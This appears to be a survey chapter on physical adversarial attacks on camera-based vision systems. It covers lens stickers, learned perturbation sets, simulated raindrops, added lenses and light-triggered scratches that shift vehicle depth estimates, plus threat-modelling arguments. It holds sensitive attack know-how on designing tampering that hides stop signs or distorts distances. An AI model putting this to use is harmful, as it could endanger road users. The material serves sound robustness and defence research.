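Li and colleagues searched for a damaging sticker using a grid of 45 by 45 positions and a palette of 10 colours. The attack was universal, meaning the dots had to work across many images of the same type of object, and targeted, meaning they had to produce a label chosen in advance. They report that they updated the perturbation set along with the attack to keep the result physically realisable. In norm-bounded testing, by contrast, the evaluator fixes the set before the search starts, and no photograph can show it to be wrong.

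If the radius, opacity and edge stay at their fitted values, the grid and palette allow 45 × 45 × 10 = 20,250 dots. An evaluator could test every dot on 1,000 images, using about 20 million runs of the network, to find the most damaging one. Testing every combination becomes impractical with two or more dots, because there are about 205 million ways to choose two and more than $10^{36}$ ways to choose ten. Any practical search for the worst ten-dot sticker can miss it, so the network's accuracy against the stickers found is only an upper bound on its accuracy against the worst one, as with PGD.

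### A large change with few choices behind it

The darkened pixel changes by 0.21, nearly seven times the usual limit of 8/255, or 0.031. The dot would stay within that limit only if its opacity fell from 30% to about 4.5%, which would make it difficult to see.

The gap is wider in L2. Suppose the dot has a radius of 40 pixels, lies wholly within the frame, has $\beta = 1$, and produces the same contrast in all three colour channels. The change at distance $\rho$ from its centre is then $0.21\,e^{-\rho^2/r^2}$. Squaring this and adding it up over the dot gives, for one channel,

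$$\int_0^\infty 0.21^2\, e^{-2\rho^2/r^2}\; 2\pi\rho\; d\rho \;=\; 0.21^2 \cdot \frac{\pi r^2}{2} \;\approx\; 111.$$

The squared change sums to 332 over three channels, so the dot's L2 norm is about 18. This is about 31 times the certified radius of 0.58 in the earlier example of randomised smoothing. An L2 certificate with that radius would cover the dot only if the dot's opacity were below 1%.

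One soft dot gives the attacker very little control, although by this measure it seems much more powerful than any attack inside the bound. Even the one-step gradient attack lets the attacker choose whether to raise or lower each of the 150,528 values in a 224-pixel image, and choose again for every image. Picking one dot from 20,250 is equivalent to about 14 yes-or-no choices, so picking ten for a sticker is equivalent to about 143, and the sticker has to stay the same for every image the camera takes.

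The two perturbation sets barely overlap, so a network could have high accuracy under either test and low accuracy under the other. Norm-bounded training might still help against dots, but only testing with dots can show whether it does.

### What the sticker achieved

Li and colleagues attacked ResNet-50, a widely used image classifier, with full access to its parameters. In the digital test, they added simulated dots to stored photographs. With ten dots, the network labelled images of computer keyboards as "mouse" 49.6% of the time. This success rate appears in the paper's abstract, but it covers only that one pair of labels and was measured without a physical sticker.

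A pattern that could not be printed reached 83%. Allowing such patterns in a test would therefore exaggerate what an attacker with a printer could do, which is the main practical reason for fitting the set of allowed patterns to real dots.

The physical test used printed stickers with six dots, placed over a camera that filmed real objects. The results cover five videos of 1,000 frames each. On average, the network gave about 52% of the frames the attacker's chosen label, about 27% the correct label, and the remaining 21% or so some other wrong label. An untargeted attack only has to cause a wrong label, and by that looser standard the attack succeeded on about 73% of the frames.

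The physical success rate is slightly higher than the digital one, but this does not mean that printed stickers work better than simulated ones. The videos show particular objects from particular viewpoints, while the digital test used many different photographs of keyboards. Neighbouring video frames are also nearly identical, so five thousand frames from five videos are much closer to five independent observations than to five thousand. A different keyboard or desk could change the result considerably.

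The video results also lack a baseline without the sticker, which the digital results have. ResNet-50 makes mistakes on ordinary video, so the dots may not have caused some of the errors in the 73%. This affects the targeted figure less, because a network with 1,000 labels will rarely output the attacker's label by chance. But keyboards often sit beside mice, and the network might label some untampered frames "mouse" if both are in view.

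*The Translucent Patch* (2020), which describes an attack on object detectors using a patch on the lens, identifies two further gaps in the sticker study. That study tested only classifiers, which give one label to the whole image, and it did not examine what happened to objects other than the target. If a sticker designed for keyboards also causes errors on cups and chairs, the camera's owner will notice sooner that something is wrong, and an evaluator who tests only keyboards will underestimate the damage.

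Li and colleagues describe the sticker's changes to the image as inconspicuous. *Scratched Lenses, Shifted Depth* objects that the sticker leaves the same visible mark on every frame, and that a routine inspection would expose it because an unfamiliar adhesive sheet on a lens has no innocent explanation. Both descriptions can be accurate, because someone watching the video may miss a faint tint even if the sheet is obvious to someone cleaning the camera. Which one matters depends on whether anyone looks at the lens.

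The experiments show that a few broad, fixed patches can make a standard classifier give some objects a wrong label chosen by the attacker. This was not obvious beforehand, because known attacks mostly relied on much finer control over the image. The experiments do not show how common the weakness is. They covered one 2019-era network and a handful of objects, and the attacker had full knowledge of the network.

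### Learning the set from pairs of images

A short formula can describe a round dot, but there is no comparable formula for greasy fingerprints or frost. Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Learning perturbation sets for robust machine learning*, replace the formula with a neural network that learns the changes from examples. Each example is a pair of images, usually a clean one, $x$, and an altered version of it, $\tilde{x}$. The method uses a conditional variational autoencoder, which has three parts:

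1. An encoder receives both images and condenses the difference between them into a short list of numbers, the code $z$.
2. A generator, $g$, receives the clean image and the code and tries to rebuild the altered image.
3. A third network predicts, from the clean image alone, the range in which the code is likely to fall. Training penalises codes outside this range as well as errors in the rebuilt image.

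After training, the generator can turn any new image into altered versions of itself, one for each code. The perturbation set contains all the versions whose codes are no larger than some radius $\varepsilon$:

$$S(x) = \{\, g(z,x) : \|z\|_2 \le \varepsilon \,\}.$$

The bound now applies to the code, so a small step can turn a clear picture into a foggy one and change every pixel a lot. The tools built for norm bounds still work. PGD searches over codes for the alteration that causes the largest loss, and randomised smoothing adds its noise to the code before the generator makes the image.

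A learned set needs checking, because nothing guarantees that the generator's output resembles real alterations. Wong and Kolter require two properties. The set has the *necessary subset* property if, for each real altered image $\tilde{x}$, it contains some image $x'$ that is close to it:

$$\text{there is an } x' \in S(x) \text{ with } d(x',\tilde{x}) \le \delta,$$

where $d$ measures the difference between two images and $\delta$ is the permitted error. As Wong and Kolter (2020) point out in a shorter account of the method, this isn't enough, because the set of all possible images satisfies it perfectly. They therefore add the *sufficient likelihood* property, which requires real altered images to have a high probability under the set when codes are drawn at random. The necessary subset property stops the set from missing real alterations, and sufficient likelihood stops it from filling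 up with unreal ones.

Wong and Kolter prove that training the autoencoder well enough produces both properties, but they also describe a gap in the proof that matters for worst-case testing. Sufficient likelihood concerns the average over random codes, so the set can still contain a few images that look nothing like a real alteration. They illustrate this with a triangular spike of height $A$ and total width $2/A^2$. The area under it is $1/A$, so as $A$ grows, the average can shrink towards zero while the worst point gets worse without limit. Random sampling would rarely hit the spike, but an attack that searches for the largest loss could find it.

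Wong and Kolter set the radius $\varepsilon$ to the size of the largest code that any altered image in a held-out validation set needs, reasoning that a set that is too large is generally better than one that omits real attacks. This is reasonable for a developer training a network to be robust, but an evaluator may then find failures on images that no alteration would produce. In their experiments on lighting, the most damaging images at the full radius began to cast dark shadows that hid the objects. Someone therefore has to look at the images that cause failures before treating them as evidence about a real camera.

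### How well the learned sets worked

The main experiment used CIFAR-10 photographs, which are 32 pixels square. Software had altered each one in 12 ways at the highest severity, including fog, frost, snow and four kinds of blur. Wong and Kolter trained classifiers in several ways and tested them on those corruptions and on three others not used in training: Gaussian blur, spatter and increased colour saturation. They also ran PGD within the learned set at a radius of 10.2, which covers the codes of about three quarters of the altered images.

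| Training | Unaltered images | Twelve corruptions | Three unseen corruptions | Worst case found in learned set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.2% | 67.0% | 68.1% | 10.1% |
| L-infinity attacks | 89.7% | 71.2% | 80.3% | 23.6% |
| The corrupted images themselves | 90.6% | 87.7% | 85.0% | 17.8% |
| Random samples from the learned set | 94.5% | 90.5% | 89.6% | 43.4% |
| PGD attacks within the learned set | 94.6% | 90.3% | 89.9% | 55.6% |

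The network trained on PGD attacks within the learned set has an advantage in the last column, because the test used the same set. Wong and Kolter say this result is unsurprising. The unseen corruptions are a fairer comparison, and the learned set also helped there, giving 89.9% accuracy compared with 85.0% for a network trained directly on the corrupted images. This may be because the generator produces blends and intermediate strengths that the original 12 corruptions don't include. Accuracy on unaltered images hardly fell, whereas L-infinity training lowered it by more than 5 percentage points.

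The results show less clearly how closely the set matches the data. The nearest image in the set differed from the real altered image by a mean squared error of 0.005. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, the typical error per value is the square root, 0.07, or about 18 brightness levels. That is more than twice the usual L-infinity limit, so robustness to the nearest approximation does not guarantee robustness to the real image, though it does make it more likely. Wong and Kolter claim only increased confidence.

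The radius also determines which kinds of alteration the test includes. At a radius of 5, the set contained all the defocus blur, motion blur and image compression, but left out fog, frost, snow and glass blur, which include the changes most similar to a hazy or scratched lens. Reporting only that a network is robust at radius 5 could therefore badly mislead readers about how it would cope with tampering.

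Wong and Kolter could certify only the smaller radii. With the most noise they tried, they certified the correct label for 39.4% of images at a radius of 3.9 and for none at 10.2. These certificates cover only what the generator can produce from codes of that size, so how much real fog or blur they cover depends on the quality of the learned set.

A second experiment used real photographs of 1,000 indoor scenes, each under 25 lighting conditions. The network had to label the material at each pixel, such as fabric or plastic. Against the worst lighting that PGD found at the full radius, a network trained under one fixed light was 14.9% accurate, one trained on all the photographs 27.1%, and one trained on attacks within the learned set 35.4%. Even the last network mislabeled most pixels. Under ordinary changes of lighting, the network trained on all the photographs did best, at 45.2%, compared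 with 41.7% for the one trained on attacks.

### Applying the method to a marked lens

Wong and Kolter did not train on images taken through marked lenses, but an evaluator could, using pairs of photographs of the same scene, one through a clean lens and one through a smeared or scratched lens, with the same lighting and camera position. Their learned set was more accurate when training always started from the unaltered image, so each scene needs a clean photograph. When they tested handwritten digits that they had rotated, resized and moved, training with one altered copy of each digit gave as small an error as training with an unlimited supply. If that also holds for lenses, photographing many scenes through one mark each would work about as well as photographing a few scenes through many marks.

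The learned set is less suited than the sticker formula, however, to testing a mark that stays fixed on the lens, because its attacks choose a new code for each image. An evaluator could use the same code for every image, but the code's effect depends on the range the generator predicts for each clean image, and training does not ensure that the same code represents the same smear in different scenes. The sticker formula's parameters describe the dot itself, so an evaluator can easily test one mark on every image by changing only the image $x$ and keeping the dot's position, colour and opacity fixed.

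### Tampering that nobody photographed

Both methods require someone to have thought of the tampering beforehand. The sticker formula covers soft coloured dots because Li and colleagues photographed dots, and a learned set needs altered images to learn from. A fitted set is more realistic than a norm bound but less general, so a network that passes the test can still fail if the attacker uses a different kind of tampering.

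The results on unseen corruptions partly address this objection, since the learned set improved accuracy on alterations absent from training. But the three new corruptions were similar to the old ones. Gaussian blur resembles defocus blur, for instance, and the other two also belonged to categories already in the training data. The test also used fixed examples rather than the worst versions an attacker could find.

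Theorists have studied what a learner can do without knowing the set. *Adversarially Robust Learning with Unknown Perturbation Sets* (2021) assumes no particular set, lets the learner interact with an attacker, and derives limits on how many interactions or successful attacks the learner needs. *Adversarially Robust Learning with Uncertain Perturbation Sets* improves on those results for a learner who knows only which family of sets the true one belongs to. For a camera, the nearest practical equivalent is to hire people to tamper with it in any way they like and add whatever succeeds to the test, though the result then depends on how inventive those people are.

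The dot formula leaves out several known kinds of tampering. *AdvRain* (2023) designs attacks that imitate raindrops on the lens, which the 50 photographs of printed dots did not cover. The scratch in *Scratched Lenses, Shifted Depth* departs further from the formula, because it has little effect without a bright light in view. An evaluator who included scratches but photographed them in even light would collect pairs of nearly identical photographs, and the fitted set would represent the scratch as harmless.

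## Scratches, raindrops and added lenses: tampering the sticker model leaves out

In the sticker formula, a pixel's new value depends only on the scene's value at that pixel and on the dot's colour and opacity. Later researchers altered cameras in ways that no setting of the formula's eight numbers can describe. Their work bears on whether a set fitted to photographs can ever contain every change a person could cause by tampering with the camera.

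A more general formula shows what is missing. Let $x_j$ be the light that reaches pixel $j$ in the untouched camera. Light from different parts of a scene adds up, so the effect of a fixed object on the lens that produces no light of its own is approximately

$$x'_i = \sum_j h_{ij}\,x_j + e_i,$$

where $h_{ij}$ is the share of pixel $j$'s light that now lands on pixel $i$, and $e_i$ is stray light from outside the frame. The sticker formula dims each pixel and adds a constant, so $h_{ij}$ is zero whenever $i$ and $j$ differ. Raindrops, extra lenses and scratches all send light from one part of the picture to another.

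### From stickers to raindrops, lenses and displays

The first extension, *The Translucent Patch* by Alon Zolfi and colleagues at Ben-Gurion University, changed the attacker's goal more than the optics. It kept the blending formula and stretched the dots into ovals, but the patch had to hide every stop sign from an object detector, a network that finds and labels many objects in one image, while leaving other objects detectable. The researchers printed the patch, placed it on a webcam and filmed driving videos from a computer screen. The detector missed 42.27% of the stop signs it had found without a patch, and 21.54% of the other objects. With a patch of randomly chosen shapes, it missed 20.57% of the stop signs, nearly half as many, and 19.27% of the other objects.

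A plain red sheet hid 93.3% of the stop signs but also 82.7% of everything else. Which of the two attacks is worse depends on whether the attacker needs the rest of the scene to look normal, and the perturbation set doesn't determine that. Zolfi and colleagues also put a plain cyan sheet over the front camera of a Tesla Model X, and the car's screen showed a red traffic light as green.

A raindrop acts as a small, irregular lens. The pixels behind it receive bent and blurred light from the surrounding scene, so their values depend on neighbouring pixels. *AdvRain* imitates this by replacing each pixel inside a drop with a weighted average of the pixels around it and adding a fish-eye distortion. It then searches for the drop positions that cause the most errors. Twenty drops reduced the accuracy of VGG-19, an older image classifier, from 100% on the unaltered test images to 59%. In one example,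 drops lowered accuracy by 3 percentage points in random positions and by 60 in chosen ones.

These results come from simulation. The developers intended to print the drops on a translucent sticker, but a flat print does not bend light as water does. The simulated drops are only 20 or 30 pixels across in an image 224 pixels wide. In the small camera described earlier, even a pinpoint on the cover would spread over about 35 pixels, so a drop could not appear this small. *AdvRain* shows that local blur in the right places can mislead a classifier, but it does not show that water on a particular lens would produce that blur.

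An added lens changes the apparent size of objects, which no arrangement of translucent dots can do. Some vehicles estimate distance from a single camera, using a network that has learned, among other cues, that cars look smaller when they are farther away. Zhou, Yan and colleagues (2024), in *Optical Lens Attack on Monocular Depth Estimation for Autonomous Driving*, placed a second lens a few centimetres in front of the camera. A concave lens shrinks objects in the image, which makes them seem farther away, and a convex lens does the opposite.

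Zhou and colleagues calculated that a concave lens 8 cm in front of the camera should make an object 9 metres away appear to be 11.4 metres away. When they added the lens, the depth network Monodepth2's estimate rose from 8.6 to 10.9 metres with a test car's camera and from 9.9 to 12.7 metres with a phone. Across the tests with concave lenses, the estimates differed from the calculated distances by 11.48% on average, though the network's error without any lens was already between 3% and 15%. With convex lenses, the average difference was 29.84%, even after leaving out cases where blur stopped a detector from finding the vehicle. Zhou and colleagues consider the device's visibility its main limitation, and note that software could detect the blur it causes.

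*Why Don't You Clean Your Glasses?* (2023) describes an attack that uses a transparent display, which can show a different pattern for each object. Success rates for fixed marks are therefore not an upper limit on what a display could achieve.

The camera's own processing also affects whether an attack works. *Physical Adversarial Attack meets Computer Vision* describes an attack that fooled a classifier on images from one image signal processor but not on images from others. A pattern that has no effect on the evaluator's camera may therefore work on the camera in service.

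Test sets have grown as researchers have published these attacks. *Adversarial Robustness of Camera-Radar Sensor Fusion for Autonomous Driving* (Zhou, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tests five systems that combine a camera with radar against eight simulated changes to camera images, including the added lens. Moderate changes caused severe errors in both object detection and depth estimation. But a larger test set can still simulate some changes poorly. This one uses standard blur filters to imitate dust and dirt on the lens, although dirt close to a lens mostly dims or hazes the scene and leaves its edges sharp.

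### How a scratch produces a streak

Qinlin He and colleagues at Clemson University developed the light-triggered scratch attack, which they call SLASH, in *Scratched Lenses, Shifted Depth*, due to appear at the NDSS security symposium in 2027. When light from a headlight or sunlight reflected off a car's bodywork crosses the scratch, some of the light spreads into a long streak across the image. Depth networks rely on outlines, shading and the place where an object meets the ground. A streak near a vehicle alters these cues, and the network has no way to identify the lens as its source.

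Two numbers describe a scratch: its angle, $\alpha$, and its offset from the centre of the cover, $b$. For a given camera, they determine a straight line in the image along which every streak from that scratch must lie. The light determines the position along the line, because the streak is centred on the point nearest to the light:

$$c = q + \big[(r-q)\cdot s\big]\,s.$$

Here $c$ is the centre of the streak and $r$ is the light's position in the image. The scratch's angle and offset determine $q$, a point on the line, and the angle determines $s$, a unit vector along it. The expression in brackets is the distance along the line from $q$ to the point nearest the light.

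Suppose the line runs horizontally along row 400 of the image. A headlight at column 1,200 and row 450 produces a streak centred on column 1,200 of row 400. If the headlight moves to column 900 and row 430, the streak's centre moves to column 900 but stays on row 400. The streak weakens as the light gets farther from the line.

This calculation requires more information than the image contains. A white van and a headlight can both be stored at the maximum brightness of 255, even though the headlight is far brighter and only it would cause a strong streak. An evaluator therefore has to write the change as $p(x, L)$, where $L$ lists the bright lights, rather than $p(x)$, which depends on the image alone. He et al. marked the lights on each target vehicle by hand.

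The streak's length follows from the blur formula for marks close to a lens, $Af/d$. In the team's camera, with a focal length $f$ of 8.5 mm, an aperture $A$ of about 3 mm and a scratch at a distance $d$ of 13 mm from the lens's entrance opening, each point of the scratch spreads over about 2 mm on the sensor. Moving the scratch to 20 mm shortens the predicted streak by 35.2%, so an attacker who misjudges the cover's position by a few millimetres will design for the wrong streak length.

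The attacker also can't adjust the scratch as the target moves, so He and colleagues searched for the angles and offsets that gave the largest average shift in estimated distance over a sequence of 3 to 20 frames showing the same vehicle. They had only four numbers to choose, an angle and an offset for each of two scratches. They tried 100 combinations and scored each from the model's output, without using gradients.

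### Simulated scratches on driving images

The simulations used 892 frames, 507 by day and 385 at night, from 33 scenes in nuScenes, a public collection of driving recordings with distances measured by laser. The researchers attacked three networks that estimate depth and three that detect objects in three dimensions. The table shows how far the scratches shifted the estimated distance to the target vehicle, as a percentage of its true distance. Negative numbers mean the vehicle seemed closer. The last column shows how much of the shift remained on scenes and vehicles the researchers had not used to search for scratches, first for the "closer" attack and then for the "farther" one.

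| Depth network | Light | Random scratches | Designed to seem closer | Designed to seem farther | Kept on unseen scenes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MonoDepth2 | Day | −3.0% | −20.3% | +14.3% | 62%, 46% |
| MonoDepth2 | Night | −7.8% | −29.1% | +8.5% | 87%, 32% |
| md4all | Day | −1.1% | −15.7% | +11.5% | 24%, 52% |
| md4all | Night | −3.3% | −32.4% | +23.0% | 43%, 90% |
| DCPI-Depth | Day | −0.6% | −9.3% | +5.0% | 69%, 69% |
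| DCPI-Depth | Night | +6.2% | −8.8% | +35.9% | 92%, 63% |

The designed scratches had a larger average effect than random ones in every row, but the margin was sometimes small. For MonoDepth2 at night, random scratches made vehicles seem 7.8% closer, while scratches designed to make them seem farther away did so by only 8.5%. The random figures average shifts in both directions, which can cancel out, so a particular random scratch may have a larger effect than the average.

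On unseen scenes, the attacks kept 24% to 92% of their original effect. A high percentage doesn't always mean a large error, since the attack that kept 92% moved estimates by only 6.9% on the original scenes and 6.3% on the new ones. But some large shifts did carry over, and against md4all at night, scratches made unseen vehicles seem 28% farther away. This shows that the attacker need not know the particular vehicle. It doesn't show that the scratch works from any viewpoint, because the new vehicles were at similar distances and in similar directions to the old ones.

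The object detectors' distance estimates shifted less, by an average of less than 9% in every case and by at most 1.3% with random scratches. By day, the designed scratches also made the detectors miss 5.8% to 8.1% of the vehicles they had found in clean images, compared with less than 1% at night.

Those low losses are partly due to the attacker's objective, which penalised any scratch that made the target disappear. Scratches designed for the depth networks made the detectors miss between 13% and 52% of the targets at night, but barely changed the estimated distances to the rest. The attack therefore transferred poorly as measured by the change in distance, but it caused more missed vehicles than the attack designed for detectors.

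Scratches also worked on depth networks they were not designed for, but the direction of the error could reverse. Scratches designed for DCPI-Depth made md4all's estimates place vehicles up to 23.7% closer, while their largest effect on DCPI-Depth itself was to make vehicles appear farther away. An attacker who doesn't know which network the camera uses could still cause an error, but would have little control over its direction.

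The engraving does not have to be perfect. A 5-degree error in its angle left at least 76% of the effect on MonoDepth2 in all four combinations of lighting and direction. A 20-degree error reduced the daytime "farther" shift from 14.3% to 4.2%.

### Tests with scratched covers

To check the simulations, the researchers mounted two cameras about 3 cm apart, one with a clean cover and one with a scratched cover, and recorded a white SUV with both. They had designed the scratches using nuScenes images and none from the test site. Results were broadly similar for acrylic and glass covers. The researchers had no laser measurements at the site, so they compared the scratched camera's estimates with the clean camera's. The figures therefore measure how much the two cameras disagreed, not how far either was from the truth.

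In the first test, the SUV stood still while the researchers changed the viewing angle. By day, the estimated distance shifted most at 15 and 45 degrees, peaking at −10.7%, and little at other angles. At night, the shift reached +16.9% at 15 degrees. With the headlights pointing straight at the cameras, the detector missed the SUV in every frame from the scratched camera and in 6.1% of frames from the clean one. With high beams, it missed the SUV in every frame from both cameras, so that failure can't be attributed to the scratch.

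In the second test, the SUV drove towards the cameras. The scratch had the most effect when the clean camera's estimate was between 15 and 30 metres, and much less outside that range. The largest relative shift came by day, when md4all estimated a distance of about 20 metres with the clean camera and 26 metres with the scratched one.

A control with the headlights off shows that the effect depends on their light. With the same scratched cover in place, md4all's estimates differed from the clean camera's by 0.1% on average and those of OVM3D, one of the detectors, by 1.6%. Neither camera lost the vehicle in any frame. In a second control, with clean covers on both cameras, the estimates agreed to within about 1.5% by day but differed by 3.3% for md4all and 5.7% for OVM3D at night, possibly because the cameras saw the headlights from slightly different angles. Small night-time shifts are therefore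 weak evidence that scratches affect the estimates, though the largest shifts are well above this difference.

A second camera did not always help. The researchers put a scratched piece of glass over one lens of a commercial stereo camera, which calculates depth by comparing two views. In the area of the resulting streak, the camera's depth reading was about 2 metres for a surface 21 metres away. This result comes from a single scene, so it does not show how often the failure happens.

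### Attempts to remove the effect

He and colleagues tested three kinds of defence on md4all, all in simulation. The most direct was software that removes lens flare from images. At night, two of these programs reduced the "farther" shift from 23.0% to 21.5% and 19.6%. They worked better by day, leaving roughly 30% to 45% of the shift. One also erased real headlights and a nearby lamp. Processing time rose from 14.6 milliseconds a frame to about 50 with one program and 170 with the other, which would limit the slower one to about six frames a second.

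General image enhancement did no better. Four programs for brightening, denoising or raising contrast left a night-time "farther" shift of 15.9% to 22.6%. The contrast program also strengthened the "closer" attack, from 32.4% to 37.8%.

The third defence was to retrain md4all with simulated scratches added to about half of its training images. The researchers then let the attacker search for new scratches against the retrained network:

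| Light | Network | Error without scratches | Closer | Farther |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Day | Original | +6.6% | −15.7% | +11.5% |
| Day | Retrained | +4.5% | −13.5% | +11.4% |
| Night | Original | +13.9% | −32.4% | +23.0% |
| Night | Retrained | +19.8% | −33.5% | +20.2% |

The retrained network was almost as vulnerable as the original to this adaptive attack, and its ordinary errors at night grew. The researchers call the method adversarial training, but they used random scratches for training, not the most damaging ones a search could find. The result shows that training on random scratches gives little protection against designed ones, but not whether training on designed scratches would help. The researchers also give no figures for the retrained network against the original scratches, so the benefit against an attacker who cannot redesign the scratch is unknown.

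### Where the scratch results apply

The attacker needs to know roughly how the camera is built, what family of model it uses, and where target vehicles will appear in the image. Manufacturers publish many camera specifications, and the attacker can get the rest from similar equipment. A scratch designed for one range of distances and angles has little effect outside that range, but it stays in place, so one suitable encounter during the camera's life may be enough.

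The attack also needs a light in the right place. At night, a front camera sees headlights mostly on oncoming vehicles, while a vehicle ahead in the same lane shows its tail lights. Too many lights can defeat the attack, because their streaks cover the target and hide the designed streak. The physical tests used covers directly in front of the lens. The attack remains untested on cameras behind a windscreen, where the glass is curved and farther from the lens.

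The researchers measured the networks' outputs and did not test driving decisions, so whether a car would brake late or swerve depends on the software and sensors that use those outputs. They showed that a scratch can leave a camera's output nearly unchanged in a test without bright lights and still cause errors of several metres when a headlight appears.

### Whether a fitted set can be complete

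An evaluator can't show that a fitted set is complete by checking how well it matches its data. The two quality tests that Wong and Kolter propose both compare the set with altered images already collected. A set fitted to scratches photographed in even light could therefore pass both tests, even though it represents scratches as harmless.

Another approach is to start from the optics and allow every possible value of the shares $h_{ij}$. A grey image 224 pixels square has about 2.5 billion of these shares. The resulting set would contain stickers, raindrops, added lenses and scratches, including designs nobody has tried. It would also contain changes that no scratch or drop could produce, such as swapping the light from two distant road signs and changing nothing else. We would learn little about tampering from a network's failure on such a change, which is also the main weakness of norm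 bounds. The set would still omit a display that changes with the scene.

Testing every case is therefore realistic only for a narrow family of changes, such as the positions and colours of a single sticker dot. Those tests justify a claim about one dot on that camera in similar light, but not about lens tampering in general. Adding raindrops and scratches to the tests would not change this.

If a scratched cover makes a network read 20 metres as 26, the network has a weakness, even if the test omitted other kinds of tampering. If a network passes, the evaluator can get some evidence of how it would handle unforeseen tampering by keeping one physical mechanism out of both training and tuning. A developer could train the network on stickers and raindrops, and the evaluator could test it with scratched covers and headlights. Passing that test would be better evidence than passing one with a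 new arrangement of dots, because a scratch changes the image in a different way. It would still be evidence about scratches, and the next attack may use something else.

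## Testing against what attackers want and are likely to do

Evaluators who can't list every way to alter a camera can still ask which alterations someone would have a reason to make. They start from the attacker's goal and work out which image changes would achieve it. They can then leave out damaging changes that no attacker would bother with, and include crude ones, such as tape over the lens, that researchers looking for subtle attacks tend to ignore.

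Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), including Goodfellow, who calls norm-bounded testing a toy game, set out this approach for machine learning in general in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*. They argue that papers on defences against small changes often cite security as their motivation but rarely describe a real attacker who would have to keep the changes small.

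### Five levels of freedom for the attacker

Gilmer and colleagues count as an adversarial example any input that an attacker designs to cause a mistake, whether or not it resembles an ordinary one. They distinguish five levels of freedom in choosing that input:

| Rule | What the attacker may submit | Motivating case |
|---|---|---|
| Indistinguishable change | A given input, altered so that nobody can tell | None found |
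| Content-preserving change | A given input, altered in any way that keeps its content | Streaming a pay-per-view boxing match past a copyright filter |
| Non-suspicious input | Anything a person would take for a real input | A disguise worn past guards by someone on a face-recognition ban list |
| Content-constrained input | Anything that carries a certain kind of content | Spam, or malware that still has to run |
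| Unconstrained input | Anything at all | Unlocking a stolen phone that recognises its owner's face |

A pirate streaming a boxing match has to start from footage of that match, while a spammer can write a message from scratch. The pirate can also alter the footage in obvious ways, because viewers will put up with odd cropping or a recording of a television screen as long as they can follow the fight.

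Gilmer and colleagues say that security research on a set of rules for attackers should give at least one realistic case in which those rules apply. They couldn't find a compelling case that required indistinguishable changes, though they describe their own cases as rough sketches. More than fifty papers on defences had used norm bounds, which come closest to that rule. An attacker may well prefer a less noticeable change, because it is easier to deny or works for longer before anyone detects it, but can still use a visible change if nothing else works.

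The taxonomy needs some adapting for a marked lens because the attacker alters the camera rather than an individual image. Whether a mark counts as non-suspicious depends on whether anyone inspects the glass or watches the video.

### Looking for an easier route to the goal

Gilmer and colleagues also propose checking whether the attacker in a scenario could reach the goal more easily without making the model mislabel anything. If so, the scenario may leave out something important about the system's security.

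In many papers, an attacker who wants self-driving cars to crash at a junction subtly alters the stop sign there. That attacker could instead put a bag over the sign or knock it down. Both methods work in any light and from any angle, and neither requires knowledge of machine learning. A subtle pattern takes expertise and may not fool the car's software. Signs also blow over in the wind, so self-driving cars have to cope with missing ones anyway.

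In another scenario, a motorist alters a number plate so that a traffic camera misreads it. People can review the photographs, and anyone who receives a wrong ticket can challenge it, so a misreading achieves little beyond prompting a human check. Gilmer and colleagues expect the motorist to prefer something that also defeats the reviewer, such as a spray that overexposes the plate in photographs, a retractable cover or fake mud. The same reasoning applies to the camera's lens, where paint defeats both the software and the reviewer but a subtle sticker defeats only the software. Research on subtle attacks often counts an attack as successful only if a person would still read the image correctly, which this motorist would consider a failure.

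The same problem affects attacks that alter a cheque so that a machine reads a larger amount. A bank teller who compares the image with the transaction will reverse it sooner than one based on an ordinary forgery, so ordinary forgery may work better. An impostor at a guarded checkpoint would do better with a convincing mask, which can fool both the guard and the software, than with patterned glasses that fool only the software.

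A cruder attack on the model is sometimes easier. Gilmer and colleagues tried two such attacks on Mądry and colleagues' digit classifier, which nobody had yet broken within its L-infinity limit. Changing only the background pixels, with no limit on the size of the change, reduced its accuracy to zero. Drawing a line across the image at a random angle caused an error after a median of six tries and required no access to the network's parameters. Both attacks are meant to leave the digit legible, and the classifier was not trained against either.

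An attacker may only need to submit ordinary inputs and wait for a mistake, which Gilmer and colleagues call the test set attack. Defences that reduce accuracy on ordinary inputs make this attack more likely to succeed. In Kang and colleagues' experiments, it would succeed more than twice as often against the network trained at 32 levels as against the ordinary one.

In the same paper, Goodfellow disagrees with part of this argument. He thinks the number of errors matters less for security than whether an attacker can easily find and repeat them. A scratch that reliably shifts a car's distance estimates when a headlight is in the right place may be more useful to an attacker than a larger number of random errors.

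He recommends choosing between models according to how often an attacker is likely to be present. Suppose a share $q$ of images come from an attacker. A defended model gives up $\Delta C$ in accuracy on ordinary images and gains $\Delta A$ on attacked ones. It makes fewer errors overall if

$$q > \frac{\Delta C}{\Delta C + \Delta A}.$$

In an example that Gilmer and colleagues reproduce from earlier work, one defence was worth using only if attackers were present at least 7.1% of the time. Wong and Kolter's results give very different thresholds for two kinds of training. L-infinity training lowered accuracy on unaltered images by 5.5 percentage points and raised it by 13.5 points against attacks from the learned set, so attackers would have to be present more than 29% of the time for it to be worth using. Training on attacks from the learned set lowered accuracy on unaltered images by 0.6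 points and raised it against those attacks by 45.5 points, so its threshold is 1.3%.

Even a $q$ of 1.3% is high for camera tampering. If one camera in 1,000 has a damaging mark for one month a year, $q$ is about 0.008%. The cheaper defence would then be worthwhile only if an error under attack did about 160 times as much harm as an ordinary error. This could be true of a car that fails to brake, but probably not of a camera that counts shoppers.

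### Evidence about real attackers

Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2022), in *Real Attackers Don’t Compute Gradients*, compared research on attacks with what companies encounter. They cite the few recorded failures as evidence that attackers mostly guess or follow rough rules of thumb. They also reviewed all 88 papers on attacks against machine learning or defences against them that four leading security conferences accepted from 2019 to 2021. Of these papers, 63% focused on computer vision, and 80% used standard benchmarks in their experiments.

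In slides for a 2023 talk on this work, Apruzzese and colleagues report that they searched the AI Incident Database, a public collection of AI failures, and found no evidence of an incident caused by adversarial examples. An optimised lens attack would count as an adversarial example, so the search found no documented use of one outside research. But the search is several years old, and the database includes only failures that someone noticed and reported.

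Apruzzese and colleagues then obtained data from a security company's detector of phishing pages, which imitate real websites to steal passwords. In July 2022 the detector could not confidently classify some 9,000 samples and passed them to human experts. Most of the pages were unlike anything in its training data. In a small subset of the rest, the researchers found decades-old tricks. This is good evidence that simple methods still confuse modern detectors, but weaker evidence that nobody uses sophisticated ones, because a page that fooled the detector completely would have looked safe and might never have reached the experts.

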